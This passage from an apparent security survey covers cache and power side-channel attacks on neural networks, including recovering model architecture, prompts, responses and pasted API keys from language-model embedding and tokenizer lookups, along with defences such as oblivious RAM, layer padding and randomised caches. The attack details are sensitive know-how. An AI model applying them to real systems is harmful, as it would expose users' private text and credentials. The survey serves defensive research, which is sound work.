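DeepCache does not directly recover how the operators connect, but it can rule out most arrangements by matching the operators' sizes, as *Cache Telepathy* does. Liu and colleagues calculate that N operators can form N × 2ᴺ⁻¹ graphs, or about 22 million for VGG16's 21 operators and 96 million for ResNet18's 23. Using the recovered sizes reduced these to 16 and 80. Comparing sizes also helps to correct mistakes. Wrong matches tended to have low similarity scores, and Liu and colleagues could fix eight of 11 errors by hand by comparing the next-best candidates with the neighbouring layers.

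The weight layouts matter to a different kind of attacker, one who reads a network's weights directly out of faulty memory chips. The compiler has rearranged those weights, so the attacker needs the layout to put them back in order.

The main doubt is how well the database works on other victims. Liu and colleagues rule out GANRED because the same operator can behave differently in two compiled networks. This should also make it harder to match a victim against recordings from other networks, though it evidently caused little trouble with VGG16 and ResNet18. But both are well-known designs, and a network with unusual layers, or one that its owner had tuned separately, would presumably have fewer close matches.

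### Hiding the access pattern

Cache partitioning would stop the attack but requires changes to the operating system or hardware. Liu and colleagues also considered two defences that change only the victim's program. The first, Path ORAM, arranges memory blocks in a tree. To fetch one block, the program reads every block on a randomly chosen path that contains it, so an observer cannot tell which block it used. This worked in simulation but required at least six times as many cache accesses, a serious drawback for a program compiled to run faster.

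The second defence adds code that touches the cache sets the original program doesn't use, so that every set appears busy. Liu and colleagues expected the overhead to be limited but did not measure it. The Glow results suggest that it could be considerable. Those programs already kept the whole L1 cache busy, and the attacker succeeded by watching the last-level cache instead. On the processor in these tests, the L1 data cache has 64 sets and the last-level cache has 16,384. An effective defence would have to make all the last-level sets appear busy within the time of each probe.

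### What a zero-knowledge proof hides

A company may want to keep its network secret while its customers want assurance that it ran that network. A zero-knowledge proof can satisfy both. The company publishes a commitment to the network, which is like a sealed record that it cannot later change. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed network produced that answer. The customer can check the proof but learns nothing from it about the network's structure or weights. This secrecy guarantee covers only the messages the customer receives. Another program on the company's server can monitor the cache while the server computes the proof.

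Deng and colleagues studied two open-source systems, EZKL and TeleSparse. Both turn the network into a large table of numbers that must satisfy fixed equations. EZKL runs the network twice for each proof. The first run only works out how large the table must be and does not save the results of the intermediate layers, so the second repeats the computation to fill in the table. A final cryptographic stage processes the whole table at once, so it reveals the approximate size of the network but little about individual layers.

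In both runs, the work depends on the layer sizes. For an ordinary convolutional layer and a single input, the prover computes

- C_out × H × W weighted sums, where C_out is the number of filters and H × W the size of the output
- C_in × K² products in each sum, where C_in is the number of input channels and K the width of the filter

The first layer of VGG16 has 3 input channels, 64 filters of 3 × 3 points and an output of 224 × 224, so it needs 3,211,264 sums of 27 products each. In the second run, EZKL finishes all 50,176 positions for one filter before starting the next, so the recording contains 64 long repetitions. The attacker can estimate the filter size from the work at each position and the number of filters from the number of repetitions. Stride, the number of points the filter moves between positions, is harder to find. It affects how much input neighbouring positions share. For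 a 3 × 3 filter, they share two thirds with a stride of one and one third with a stride of two.

A fast inference library would obscure these relations by rearranging the loops. EZKL leaves them visible, so in this respect it is an easier target than the compiled networks in DeepCache.

Each run also separates layers that look alike in the other. Convolution and pooling look alike in the first run because both slide a window across the image, but they differ in the second, where convolution multiplies and pooling sorts. Convolutional and fully connected layers look similar in the second run, but only convolutional layers slide a window in the first.

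### How ZKCache works and what it recovered

The attacker first compiles single operators with the same proving system and records each one 60 times. As in DeepCache, contrastive learning turns the recordings into short lists of numbers for comparison. ZKCache keeps several candidates for each operator and rejects or penalises those that conflict with the equations above or with the sizes of neighbouring layers. It also searches for shortcuts between layers by matching dimensions.

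Deng and colleagues used the same model of processor as Liu and colleagues and monitored 64 sets of the last-level cache. They ran 30 trials for each combination of system and network, with a single recording per trial:

| | EZKL, VGG16 | EZKL, ResNet-18 | TeleSparse, VGG16 | TeleSparse, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator types | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Settings | 95.6% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% |
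| Trials with all types and connections right | 93.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Operators present in the database | 97.3% | 95.9% | 94.6% | 91.8% |

On average, ZKCache identified 98.6% of operator types and 93.2% of settings. The contrastive networks alone reached 86.7% and 85.8%, and the rest of the accuracy came from knowledge of the prover's public code and of how layers fit together. Timing alone gave 58.2% and 36.4%.

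The test conditions favoured the attacker. The prover ran without a virtual machine, and the attacker made the practice recordings on the same computer. Deng and colleagues fixed the victim and attacker to separate cores and turned off the processor's automatic speed changes. A busy cloud server would add noise, and the attacker would have to practise on similar hardware. Like DeepCache, ZKCache cannot exactly match an operator whose settings are missing from its database.

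### Making layers look the same size

Deng and colleagues reported the leak to both development teams before publication and proposed a defence in which a compiler groups similar convolutional layers and pads each layer with zeros to the largest dimensions in its group. All the layers in a group then do the same amount of work. For example, two neighbouring layers in VGG16 both have 128 filters, but one has 64 input channels and the other has 128. If the compiler grouped them, both would run with 128 input channels, and the smaller layer would do twice its normal work. The developer limits the extra work, and the compiler makes as few groups as those limits allow.

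They tested this on TeleSparse with VGG16, allowing up to four times the original work for any one layer and twice the original work overall. Proving took 1.53 times as long, and the share of settings that ZKCache recovered fell from 92.7% to 24.6%. The overhead is much lower than Path ORAM's, although the two are not directly comparable because one is measured in running time and the other in cache accesses.

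The 24.6% figure probably overstates the protection. The defence does not hide operator types, and every convolutional layer in VGG16 uses ungrouped 3 × 3 filters with a stride of 1 and a border one point wide. An attacker who guessed these common values for all 13 layers would get 52 of the network's 113 settings right, or 46%. The numbers of filters and channels are harder to guess, but the order of the operators may be enough to identify a published network such as VGG16, for which these numbers are public. The defence is more useful for a network that cannot be identified from its sequence of layers.

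## Language-model text read from the CPU cache

The cache attacks described so far recovered a network's structure but not its data, because matrix multiplication reads the same addresses whatever the numbers are. But a language model begins by looking up each word in a table, and the address it reads depends on the word. In 2025, two groups used this lookup to read text from language models running on the same computer as the attacker.

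### Tokens and the embedding table

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its ID, a number from a fixed vocabulary. The language model then converts each ID into an embedding, a list of numbers it can calculate with. The embeddings are stored in a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary.

According to *SLAC*, TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion weights, has 32,000 tokens and a 4 KB row for each, so the table takes up about 131 MB. A row's address is the start of the table plus the token's ID times the row size. Token 5,000's row begins 20,480,000 bytes into the table, and token 5,001's begins 4,096 bytes later. On an Intel processor, each row fills 64 cache lines that no other token uses, so an attacker who finds that the victim has loaded one of these lines knows which token the model has processed.

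Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Know What You Said* that the lookup is a shortcut for a matrix multiplication. Multiplying the table by a vector with a one at the token's position and zeros elsewhere gives the same row. Programs skip the multiplications by zero and fetch the row directly, which saves computation but makes the address depend on the token.

The lookup exposes the model's responses as well as the user's prompts. A language model generates one token at a time and uses each one as input to produce the next, so nearly every token of the response is also looked up in the table.

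### Watching many tokens or watching them reliably

In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) applied Flush+Reload to the embedding table. They ran models in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running them locally, on a machine with an Intel Comet Lake server CPU and an Nvidia 2070S GPU. The attacker is an ordinary program on the same CPU. It has no access to the GPU, but it must share the memory that holds the model file. The file lists the table's position and size.

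Adiletta and Sunar could observe the lookups from the CPU, and they suspected this was because Nvidia's software keeps CPU and GPU copies of the data synchronised. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that llama.cpp performs the lookup on the CPU by default, even when the GPU does the rest of the work.

The attacker checks a list of tokens one after another and then starts again. A longer list covers more of the text, but the attacker takes longer to return to each row, and other data may have evicted it by then. Suppose that each check takes 0.2 microseconds and that a row stays in the cache for 50 microseconds after the victim reads it:

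| Tokens watched | Time per round | Chance of catching each use | Share of the text these tokens make up | Share of the text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 µs | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 200 | 40 µs | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 80 µs | 62.5% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 200 µs | 25% | 70% | 17.5% |

These numbers are invented, but Adiletta and Sunar found the same pattern, with the best results at around 200 tokens. Each additional 100 microseconds of work after a hit also made the attacker miss another 5% or so of the tokens, so the attacker does best to leave the analysis until later.

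To test the attack on ordinary English, Adiletta and Sunar asked Llama 3.1 8B questions from the website Quora and monitored the cache for the tokens that are most common in film scripts. They recovered up to 40% of the tokens in a response from a single run. But the most common tokens are mostly words such as "the" and "and", so the recovered tokens carry much less than 40% of the meaning.

API keys, the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves to online services, are easier targets because they draw on fewer tokens. In the test case, a user pastes a key into a prompt and asks for a script that contains it. Adiletta and Sunar generated 100,000 random keys of 32 hexadecimal digits to see which tokens occurred most often. The top 250 covered 86.3% of a key on average, but they covered an entire key only 1.4% of the time. The top 1,250 covered an entire key 83.4% of the time, but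 this is too many to watch reliably. The attacker therefore watches a few hundred and switches to different ones each time the key reappears. The table shows how many interactions this took in practice:

| Tokens watched | To recover 50% of the key | To recover 80% | To recover 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7 | 66 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 33 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 400 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

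A single interaction typically revealed 80–90% of the key. That may be enough for an attacker who can test guesses freely, because about 17 million possibilities remain if six of the 32 digits are missing and their positions are known.

### Repairing the text with timing

Gao and colleagues watched the whole vocabulary by dividing the table among several threads. Their main test machine had an Intel Core i9-13900K and an Nvidia RTX 3060, and the attack also worked on Intel processors from the generations before and after. The attacker's program needs no special privileges and never queries the model. It only has to open the model file for reading, because the operating system then gives it the same copy in memory as the program running the model.

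The first difficulty came from the processor's prefetchers, which are circuits that load data a program is likely to need. One prefetcher on the 13900K loaded almost every row that the attacker was about to check. This produced 5.6 million false hits per second until Gao and colleagues changed how their program stored the addresses.

They dealt with the remaining errors by using the steady pace at which a model generates text. In one recording, a new token appeared about every 10 milliseconds. Suppose the attacker sees hits at 0, 10, 20, 40, 43 and 50 milliseconds. The gap between 20 and 40 is twice the usual length, so the attacker has probably missed a token at 30. The hit at 43 doesn't fit the 10-millisecond spacing, so it is probably false.

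Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to make these repairs. They trained it on public text with simulated timestamps, deleting some tokens and adding others at random, so they needed no recordings from the victim. The accuracy of the recovered responses fell by 12.7 percentage points when they withheld the timing from the model, and by 10.3 points when they left out the model. Most of the text therefore came directly from the cache, and using the model without timing gave slightly less accurate results than using no model.

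Prompts are harder to recover than responses because the model processes all of a prompt's tokens at once. The attacker can learn from the cache which tokens the prompt contains, but not their order. A second language model then orders them using the recovered response, since responses often repeat parts of the prompt.

Across five models and five sets of prompts, average character-level similarity to the original text was 94.8% for recovered responses and 82.7% for recovered prompts. The prompt average mostly reflects short prompts. Similarity was 80–91% for questions of about 12 tokens, but only 32–34% for prompts of around 200 tokens.

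Gao and colleagues also found that 99.9% of recovered prompts were close enough in meaning to the originals to expose private content. That figure exaggerates what the cache reveals about a prompt. In a separate test, they reconstructed prompts from the recovered responses alone, and 95.8% still counted as successes, compared with 99.7% when they also used the list of prompt tokens. The list made a larger difference to character-level similarity, which was 55.2% without it and 76.2% with it.

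The attack worked on all ten tested programs when the model ran on the CPU, and on nine when it used a GPU. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers library, which does the lookup on the GPU.

### Attacks in 2026 that need no shared model data

The attack in *SLAC* observes lookups on the GPU of Apple's M1 chip through the 4,096-set cache that the GPU shares with the CPU. This is a form of Prime+Probe, so it cannot identify individual rows. TinyLlama's rows fall into 128 separate groups of sets, so each lookup reveals one group. The researchers considered only the 3,000 most common tokens, which leaves about 23 candidates per group. They used their own copy of the model to choose the candidate that best fit the text so far.

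An attacker using only the CPU recovered 71–73% of TinyLlama's output tokens and 79–85% of GPT-2 Medium's. The rate was higher for GPT-2 Medium because its smaller rows form 256 groups, each with about half as many candidates. An attacker who could also use the GPU to fill the cache recovered up to 89%. Given a list of possible diseases or company stock symbols, the attacker could also identify the one in a prompt with 76–81% accuracy using only the CPU. Timing is presumably the main obstacle to using this attack in practice, because filling the cache from the CPU takes about 7 milliseconds and checking it takes about 5, while the rest of the model soon sends far more data through the same cache.

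Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, attacked the last step instead. After the model has chosen a token's ID, the CPU looks up the corresponding text in a second table. This happens in any kind of language model, even when the GPU does the embedding lookup. By contrast, attacks based on observing a model's choice of "experts" (specialised sub-networks) only work on models that have them.

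The attacker runs on the second thread of the victim's physical core. It uses Flush+Reload on the tokenizer's shared code to detect when a lookup is about to happen, then uses Prime+Probe on the L1 cache. That cache has only 64 sets, so each corresponds to about 500 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000 and about 2,000 in one of 128,000. A classifier that Weiss and colleagues trained on single recordings identified the right token less than 1% of the time. They therefore sorted the recordings into 64 groups and trained a language model to translate sequences of groups into text, using context to infer each token.

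This attack needs more preparation than Gao and colleagues' attack. The attacker must first query the running model to learn which tokens produce which cache patterns. About 250 requests to repeat chosen tokens were enough and took six minutes. Roughly 7,650 ordinary questions worked about as well but took three hours. Training the language models then took up to six hours for the openings of responses and up to four days for the rest. The attacker must repeat all of this if the victim restarts the program, because the table's position in memory changes.

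In tests on a laptop and a desktop with Intel processors, another AI model judged 57–87% of the reconstructed answers to general questions equivalent to the originals. Its judgments were lenient, and in one example it accepted a sentence about cyanobacteria and fungi when the original was about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. These tests also matched cache recordings to existing texts instead of recording live conversations. In a live test on OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents on a user's own computer, the success rate for response openings was 30%, compared with 62% in the equivalent controlled test.

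### Lookups that hide the token

The simplest defence against the two 2025 attacks is to give each program a private copy of the model. Gao and colleagues found that this made llama.cpp load 17% more slowly and increased memory use by nearly 32% when two or more copies were running. Private copies work only if the operating system does not merge identical pages, and they do not stop Prime+Probe. Turning off the second thread on each core blocks the attack of Weiss and colleagues, but they say this reduces performance by 25–35%.

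A more general defence is to make the addresses independent of the token, for example by reading every row of the embedding table each time and keeping only the one needed. For TinyLlama, this would mean reading 131 MB per token instead of 4 KB. Adiletta and Sunar suggested such uniform access but did not measure the overhead. *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) is about protecting embedding lookups in both language models and recommendation systems.

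In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) protected the tokenizer's tables in cloud services that run a model inside an encrypted virtual machine to keep conversations secret from the cloud operator. The encryption hides the contents of memory but not which addresses the program uses. They describe an earlier attack that reconstructed prompts with over 90% similarity by observing the tokenizer in such a machine.

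OTRO uses a form of oblivious RAM, the family of methods that includes Path ORAM. It stores the table in a secret random order and never reads the same position twice before reshuffling. Entries it has already read stay in a small buffer, which it searches in full each time. If it needs one of them again, it reads an unused dummy position in the table, so an observer sees only a series of random positions.

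Reshuffling is slow, and a basic version of this method made tokenization 114 times slower. But the tables' contents never change while the model is running, so Lee and colleagues could keep up to 40 copies in different orders and reshuffle the used ones in the background. They also split long prompts into parts, so that the CPU could tokenize one part while the GPU processed the previous one.

For three of the four models tested, the wait for the first token roughly doubled with prompts of 2,000 words. With 100,000 words, it was 2–4% shorter than in the unprotected system, which tokenized the whole prompt before the GPU started. The fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, processed prompts too quickly to hide the extra work, and its wait remained 1.4 to 1.9 times as long for prompts of more than 16,000 words. The tokenizer's copies used 1.2 to 2.4 GB of memory.

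Protecting the table that turns IDs back into text slowed the program much less, adding under 1% to the time between tokens, because the program uses this table only once per token. This protection should also stop the attack by Weiss and colleagues. OTRO does not protect the embedding table, which Lee and colleagues assume is in GPU memory that the attacker cannot observe. A program that looks up embeddings on the CPU would still need a separate defence.

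OTRO also leaves the prompt's length visible. Lee and colleagues calculated how much this would help an attacker who knew that the prompt was one of 20,000 on a list. Length alone narrowed the choice to the equivalent of about 47 prompts, or about two if the prompt was longer than 500 bytes. Length would not reveal the text of a prompt that was not on the list.

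## How cache configuration changes the leakage

The attacks described so far each ran on only a few processors, so they show little about whether a different cache would have leaked less. The size and organisation of a commercial processor's caches are fixed, so researchers usually vary them in simulation. Most of these simulation studies attacked encryption programs, and their results only partly apply to neural networks.

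### What each setting changes

A larger cache holds more of the victim's data, so the victim fetches less from slower memory and its running time varies less. An attacker using Prime+Probe can scan a cache with fewer sets more quickly and so detect shorter events, but each scan gives less detail about the addresses. In simulations, *Side-channel Vulnerability Factor* (Demme, Martin and colleagues, 2012) found that scanning speed mattered more than address detail.

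Line size limits how precisely an attacker can locate an access. If a table has 4-byte entries, a 64-byte line holds 16 of them and a 128-byte line holds 32, and the attacker cannot tell which entry in a line the victim read. With higher associativity, the attacker must load more lines to fill a set, and the victim's own lines are less likely to evict each other.

The replacement policy decides which line leaves a full set. A policy that evicts the least recently used line (LRU) is predictable, which makes Prime+Probe easier. It also leaks information through cache hits, because even a hit changes the order in which lines will leave. A first-in, first-out policy (FIFO) updates its order only on a miss. In simulations for *Leaking Information Through Cache LRU States* (2019), using FIFO or random replacement in the L1 data cache raised the miss rate only slightly, and for some programs lowered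 it.

However, *On the Incomparability of Cache Algorithms in Terms of Timing Leakage* (2018) shows that neither FIFO nor LRU leaks less in every case. *Security Analysis of Cache Replacement Policies* (2017) gives upper limits on the leakage to an attacker who shares memory with the victim. For associativity A, the limit is 2ᴬ for LRU and (A + 1)! for FIFO. For an 8-way cache, these limits are 256 and 362,880.

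An inclusive last-level cache lets an attacker on another core evict the victim's data from its private caches too. This is harder with a non-inclusive cache, but still possible. *CacheFX* (Genkin, Kosasih and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack that uses the directories of non-inclusive caches in a similar way.

### Seven settings and one attack on AES

*Comparative Measurement of Cache Configurations' Impacts on Cache Timing Side-Channel Attacks* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) varied seven settings of a two-level cache in gem5, a detailed processor simulator. The victim was the AES cipher in OpenSSL 1.0.2, which looks up precomputed results in a 4 KB table at addresses that depend on the key.

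They used an attack by Daniel Bernstein that measures only the total time of each encryption:

1. The attacker times about 4.2 million encryptions with a known key and records how the time depends on the input.
2. The attacker times the same number with the secret key.
3. The attacker compares the two sets of timings and rules out values for each byte of the secret key.
4. The attacker tries all the keys that remain.

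To compare attacks that succeed to different degrees, Yu and colleagues defined the equivalent key length:

EKL = 1 − (Σₖ log₂ vₖ) / 8n

Here n is the number of bytes in the key and vₖ is the number of values still possible for byte k after step 3. An EKL of 0 means the attacker has ruled out nothing, and 1 means the attacker has the whole key. If four values remain for each of 16 bytes, the EKL is 1 − 32/128 = 0.75, which leaves 2³² (about 4.3 billion) keys to try. Yu and colleagues considered 0.8 a practical target, which leaves about 51 million keys for a key of the same length.

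| Setting | Range | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Private cache size | 2–32 KB | Harder with a larger cache, especially from 4 to 8 KB |
| Private cache associativity | 2–32 ways | Harder with more ways, up to 16 |
| Shared cache size | 2–32 MB | Very little |
| Shared cache associativity | 2–32 ways | Very little |
| Line size | 32–128 bytes | Small and irregular |
| Replacement policy | LRU, least frequently used, FIFO, random | Easiest with random, then FIFO |
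| Inclusion | Inclusive or exclusive | Harder with exclusive |

The sharp change between 4 and 8 KB reflects the size of the AES table, because few lookups miss once the whole table fits in the private cache. Other activity still evicts parts of the table, so the attack sometimes works. An exclusive shared cache holds only lines that are not in the private caches, so evicting a line from it does not remove the victim's private copy. Running a memory-intensive program on the neighbouring core made the attack about ten times easier, whatever the size of the shared cache.

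The measurements contradict two statements in the paper's discussion section, that exclusive caches make the attack easier and that random replacement could be a defence. Random replacement was the least effective policy against this attack because it evicts table entries that the victim is about to use again, and the attack benefits from every resulting miss. It might well hinder an attacker using Prime+Probe.

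The settings also affect one another. Demme and colleagues simulated 34,020 configurations running the RSA cipher and measured the correlation between patterns in the victim's memory use and patterns in the attacker's recording. Two configurations resembled real processors that other researchers had already attacked. The correlation was 0.73 for the one with an 8 KB L1 cache and 0.27 for the one with a 32 KB L1 cache. The attack on the real processor with the larger cache had needed a neural network to filter out noise. Two invented designs scored 0.86 and 0.01, although both divided their caches between programs. In the leakier design, the victim and attacker shared a core and its 1 KB L1 cache, while in the other they shared only the L2 cache.

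### Timing differences on real RISC-V processors

*Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (Austa, Mühlberg and Dricot, 2025) tested three commercial cores that use RISC-V, an open instruction set. The tests were adapted from *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Caches' Vulnerability to Timing Attacks* (2019), which was built for Intel and AMD processors. The suite covers 88 types of vulnerability in the L1 data cache, including Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe. Each type has three steps, which put part of the cache into a known state, change that state, and time a memory operation.

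The suite tests each type in several ways, for example with reads or writes. The last column shows how many of the 288 tests that could run on all three cores found a timing difference.

| Core | L1 data cache | L2 cache | Types found | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head C910 | 64 KB, 2-way, FIFO | 1 MB, 16-way, FIFO | 70 of 88 | 30% |
| SiFive U54 | 32 KB, 8-way, random | 2 MB, 16-way, probably approximate LRU | 64 of 88 | 51% |
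| SiFive U74 | 32 KB, 8-way, random | 2 MB, 16-way, random | 77 of 88 | 61% |

Fifty-eight of the types (65.9%) appeared on all three cores, and six (6.8%) appeared on none. The cores agreed less closely when compared on the same version of a test, with only 37.5% of the types appearing on all three.

Random replacement did not remove the leakage, because the U74 uses it at both levels and had the most types. But these results cannot show which cache settings are safer. The U54 and U74 have the same L1 settings and still differ by 13 types, some of which Austa and colleagues suspect are false positives. The C910 also keeps its cores' caches consistent in a different way and lets ordinary programs use a flush instruction, which Austa and colleagues recommend restricting. A positive test means only that an attacker could measure a timing difference, and whether this reveals a secret depends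 on the victim program.

### Power traces from twelve configurations

The cache also affects power consumption, which matters to an attacker who practises on one device and then attacks another. In *Inter-Architecture Portability of Artificial Neural Networks and Side Channel Attacks*, Gopale, Ditzler and colleagues (2022) simulated an Arm Cortex-A32 core with 12 combinations of caches and memory. The L1 caches were 2-way or 8-way, and the L2 cache was 2 MB, 4 MB or absent. For each configuration, they generated about 2.3 million power traces of AES encryption and trained neural networks to identify the first byte of the key.

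The simplest type of network was more than 99.9% accurate on new traces from the configuration it was trained on, but less than 12.1% accurate on a test set that combined all 12 configurations. Most of its correct answers came from the training configuration, which made up a twelfth of the test set. One network was 100% accurate on its own configuration and 11.2% accurate overall, so its accuracy on the other eleven was only about 3%, compared with 0.4% for guessing. Different caches presumably make the processor wait at different points, which shifts the part of a trace that leaks information.

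Training on several configurations largely solved this problem, even though Gopale and colleagues kept the total number of training traces the same. Accuracy on the combined test set rose to 37–46% after training on one pair of configurations and to 98–99.9% with two different sets of six. An unfamiliar cache therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can collect training traces from a good range of similar devices. However, real measurements would be noisier than these simulated traces, and all 12 configurations used the same core.

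### What carries over to neural networks

None of these studies used a neural network as the victim. The AES results don't apply to protecting weights from a cache attack, because AES reads addresses that depend on its key, while GEMM reads the same addresses whatever the weights are. The closest parallel to AES is a language model's embedding table, where the address of each lookup depends on the token. AES became safer when its 4 KB table fitted in the private cache, but TinyLlama's 131 MB table is too large to fit. Larger cache lines would not help either, since each 4 KB row would still fill 32 lines of 128 bytes.

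For model structure, cache size can have the opposite effect from the one in the AES study. In the DeepCache experiments, the pattern of a loop that filled the L1 cache was visible only in the much larger last-level cache. Libraries also choose block sizes to fit the cache, so an attacker may have to measure them again on a different processor, but the attack may be no harder. Prefetchers add uncertainty because they work best on regular access patterns like those of GEMM, and the gem5 study did not simulate them.

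Hadad and Guri (2026), in *Shape and Substance*, ran a neural network on two processors with different caches. The victim was a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. It divides a portrait image into three patches and a square one into five, so its running time reveals the image's shape. Hadad and Guri also counted last-level cache misses, using hardware counters that Linux may make available to ordinary programs:

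| | Intel Core i7-13700, 30 MB | AMD Ryzen 9 7950X, 64 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Time for portrait and square images | 49 and 111 s | 18 and 29 s |
| Misses for random noise and X-rays | 16.9 and 17.9 billion | 4.6 and 4.6 billion |

On the Intel processor, a simple classifier that used time and cache misses identified which of four kinds of synthetic image the model was processing with 84% accuracy. On the AMD processor, the difference in cache misses disappeared, which Hadad and Guri attribute to its larger cache.

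This is weak evidence about cache size because the processors differ in many other ways. The AMD processor's 64 MB cache is also split into two halves that each serve eight cores, so the single core on which Hadad and Guri ran the model was served by only one half. The cause of the difference on the Intel processor is also uncertain. Hadad and Guri suggest that detailed images make the model process more features, but ordinary matrix code does the same work for any image of a given size. The running times differ because five patches take more work than three, so no change to the cache would hide that difference.

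### Partitioning the cache

Partitioning gives each program, or group of programs, its own part of the cache, usually by dividing the ways. In a 12-way cache, the victim might get four ways in every set and all other programs the remaining eight, so neither side could evict the other's lines. Some Intel processors can reserve part of the shared cache like this using Cache Allocation Technology.

Genkin and colleagues simulated nine cache designs and found that attacks on encryption worked against every design without partitioning. They concluded that partitioning is preferable for security. However, partitioning prevents a program from using cache space that others leave idle. If a neural network has a smaller share of the cache, the library's blocks may also no longer fit.

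### Randomising where lines go

Randomised mapping leaves the cache shared but makes it hard for an attacker to find addresses that compete with the victim's. The main designs work as follows:

- CEASER encrypts each address before using it to choose a set, and changes the key from time to time.
- CEASER-S and ScatterCache also divide the ways into groups and choose a different set in each group.
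- MIRAGE evicts a random line from the entire cache, so a new line reveals nothing about the set it belongs to. An 8-way version needs 75% more tags, the labels that identify cached lines, according to Cao and Saileshwar (2025), in *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE*.
- SassCache limits each program to a randomly chosen part of the cache that overlaps only partly with the others, which makes it a form of partitioning as well.

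Chakraborty, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Evaluation of Randomized Cache Designs against Cache Occupancy*, compared these designs in gem5 using a 16 MB last-level cache and a standard set of test programs. The table shows the change in cache misses relative to an ordinary cache with the same replacement policy:

| Design | Random | Approximate LRU | FIFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEASER | +6.7% | +10.3% | +13.1% |
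| CEASER-S | +1.1% | +9.1% | −1.4% |
| ScatterCache | +1.1% | +9.1% | −1.4% |
| MIRAGE | 0.0% | +4.0% | +8.2% |
| SassCache | +13.9% | not tested | +69.2% |

Running time would normally change by less than this, because programs spend only part of their time waiting for memory. SassCache had the largest overhead because a program cannot use the whole cache even when it needs to.

Only SassCache is designed to resist occupancy attacks, in which the attacker fills much of the cache and measures how much of this data the victim displaces. Chakraborty and colleagues reported using such an attack to recover an AES key from a simulated MIRAGE cache. Cao and Saileshwar, one of whom helped design MIRAGE, found that the simulation had reset its random number generator to the same seed before every encryption, so the supposedly random evictions followed the same sequence each time. When they corrected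 this, the attack failed.

In their reply, *Addendum*, Chakraborty, Mishra and colleagues (2025) showed that timings from the corrected version still differed measurably between two keys, but did not recover a key from it. MIRAGE's designers had never claimed that it hides occupancy.

Occupancy could be a more serious problem for neural networks than for AES. The AES table fills only 64 of the 262,144 lines in a 16 MB cache. The weights of the convolutional layer used as an example for *Cache Telepathy* would fill 18,432 lines in single precision, or 7% of the cache. An attacker should find it much easier to detect such a layer, and perhaps estimate its size, than to distinguish two AES keys.

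Randomised mapping can also reduce power leakage. In *PARAM*, Arsath K F, Ganesan and colleagues (2019) found that the power consumption of a RISC-V processor's cache revealed more about addresses than about the data stored there. They scrambled both, and also fixed leaks that the chip-design software had introduced. An attacker needed about 62,000 traces to recover an AES key from the original processor, but failed with a million traces from the modified one. The changes increased the processor's logic by 43% and lowered its maximum clock speed from 48 to 33 MHz.

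Scrambling addresses would do little to protect a neural network's weights. Scrambling the data should help more, but the processor has to unscramble each weight before multiplying it. Arsath K F and colleagues left the arithmetic unit unprotected, so an attacker could still try correlation power analysis on the multiplications.

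## Multiple instruction issue on Arm processors

PARAM left the processor's arithmetic unit exposed to a power probe. If a processor can start two instructions in one clock cycle, the probe's readings depend partly on which instructions start together. Multiple issue can also leak information without a probe, because two programs on one core compete for its execution units. Most of the power and EM experiments below used Arm processors, while the experiments on competing programs used Intel and AMD ones.

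### Which value replaces which

A pipeline has buffers between its stages, and each buffer holds a value for the next stage. When a new value overwrites an old one, the power consumption depends on their Hamming distance, the number of bits that flip.

Suppose a processor computes three products in a row:

- 0x3A, or 0011 1010 in binary
- 0xC5, or 1100 0101
- 0x3B, or 0011 1011

A single-issue core sends the operands of all three multiplications, 0x3A, 0xC5 and 0x3B, through one buffer. Replacing 0x3A with 0xC5 flips all 8 bits, and replacing 0xC5 with 0x3B flips 7. If a dual-issue core starts the first two multiplications together, each uses its own pipe and buffer. If the third then follows the first down the same pipe, 0x3B replaces 0x3A instead of 0xC5, and only 1 bit flips.

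| | Value that 0x3B replaces | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Issued singly | 0xC5 | 7 |
| First two issued together | 0x3A | 1 |

In correlation power analysis (CPA), an attacker who assumes single issue would compare the third product with the wrong neighbour, and even the correct guess might not stand out. But the attacker can test both assumptions on the same traces, so dual issue alone is a weak defence.

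The example is idealised because it needs two multipliers. The dual-issue Arm cores described below have only one integer multiplier and never start two integer multiplications at the same time. The same effect occurs with additions and other simple instructions.

### Working out a pipeline from its speed

To predict these overlaps, an attacker or defender needs to know which instructions the processor pairs. Manufacturers rarely publish this in full. Barenghi and Pelosi (2018) worked out the pairings for the Arm Cortex-A7 in *Side-channel security of superscalar CPUs* by measuring the average number of clock cycles per instruction (CPI). The Cortex-A7 has an eight-stage pipeline and executes instructions in program order. It can issue two instructions at once, but only in certain combinations.

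Barenghi and Pelosi's test program repeated a pair of instructions 200 times. If the core issues both instructions in a pair together, the 400 instructions take about 200 cycles, or 0.5 cycles per instruction. If it issues them separately, they take 400 cycles, or 1 cycle per instruction. The researchers also ran versions in which each instruction needed the result of the one before, which prevents pairing, and compared the times.

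They used a commercial development board with its clock fixed at 120 MHz. The program raised the voltage on an output pin when it started and lowered it when it finished, and an oscilloscope measured the interval. They repeated each test in a loop so that the caches already held everything the program needed.

The results revealed much of the pipeline's layout:

| Observation | Conclusion |
|---|---|
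| Two independent move instructions have a CPI of 0.5 | The core can issue two instructions per cycle |
| Two additions pair only if one of them adds a constant | The core can read three registers per cycle, but two ordinary additions need four |
| A multiplication pairs with a branch but not with other arithmetic | Only one of the two arithmetic units can multiply |
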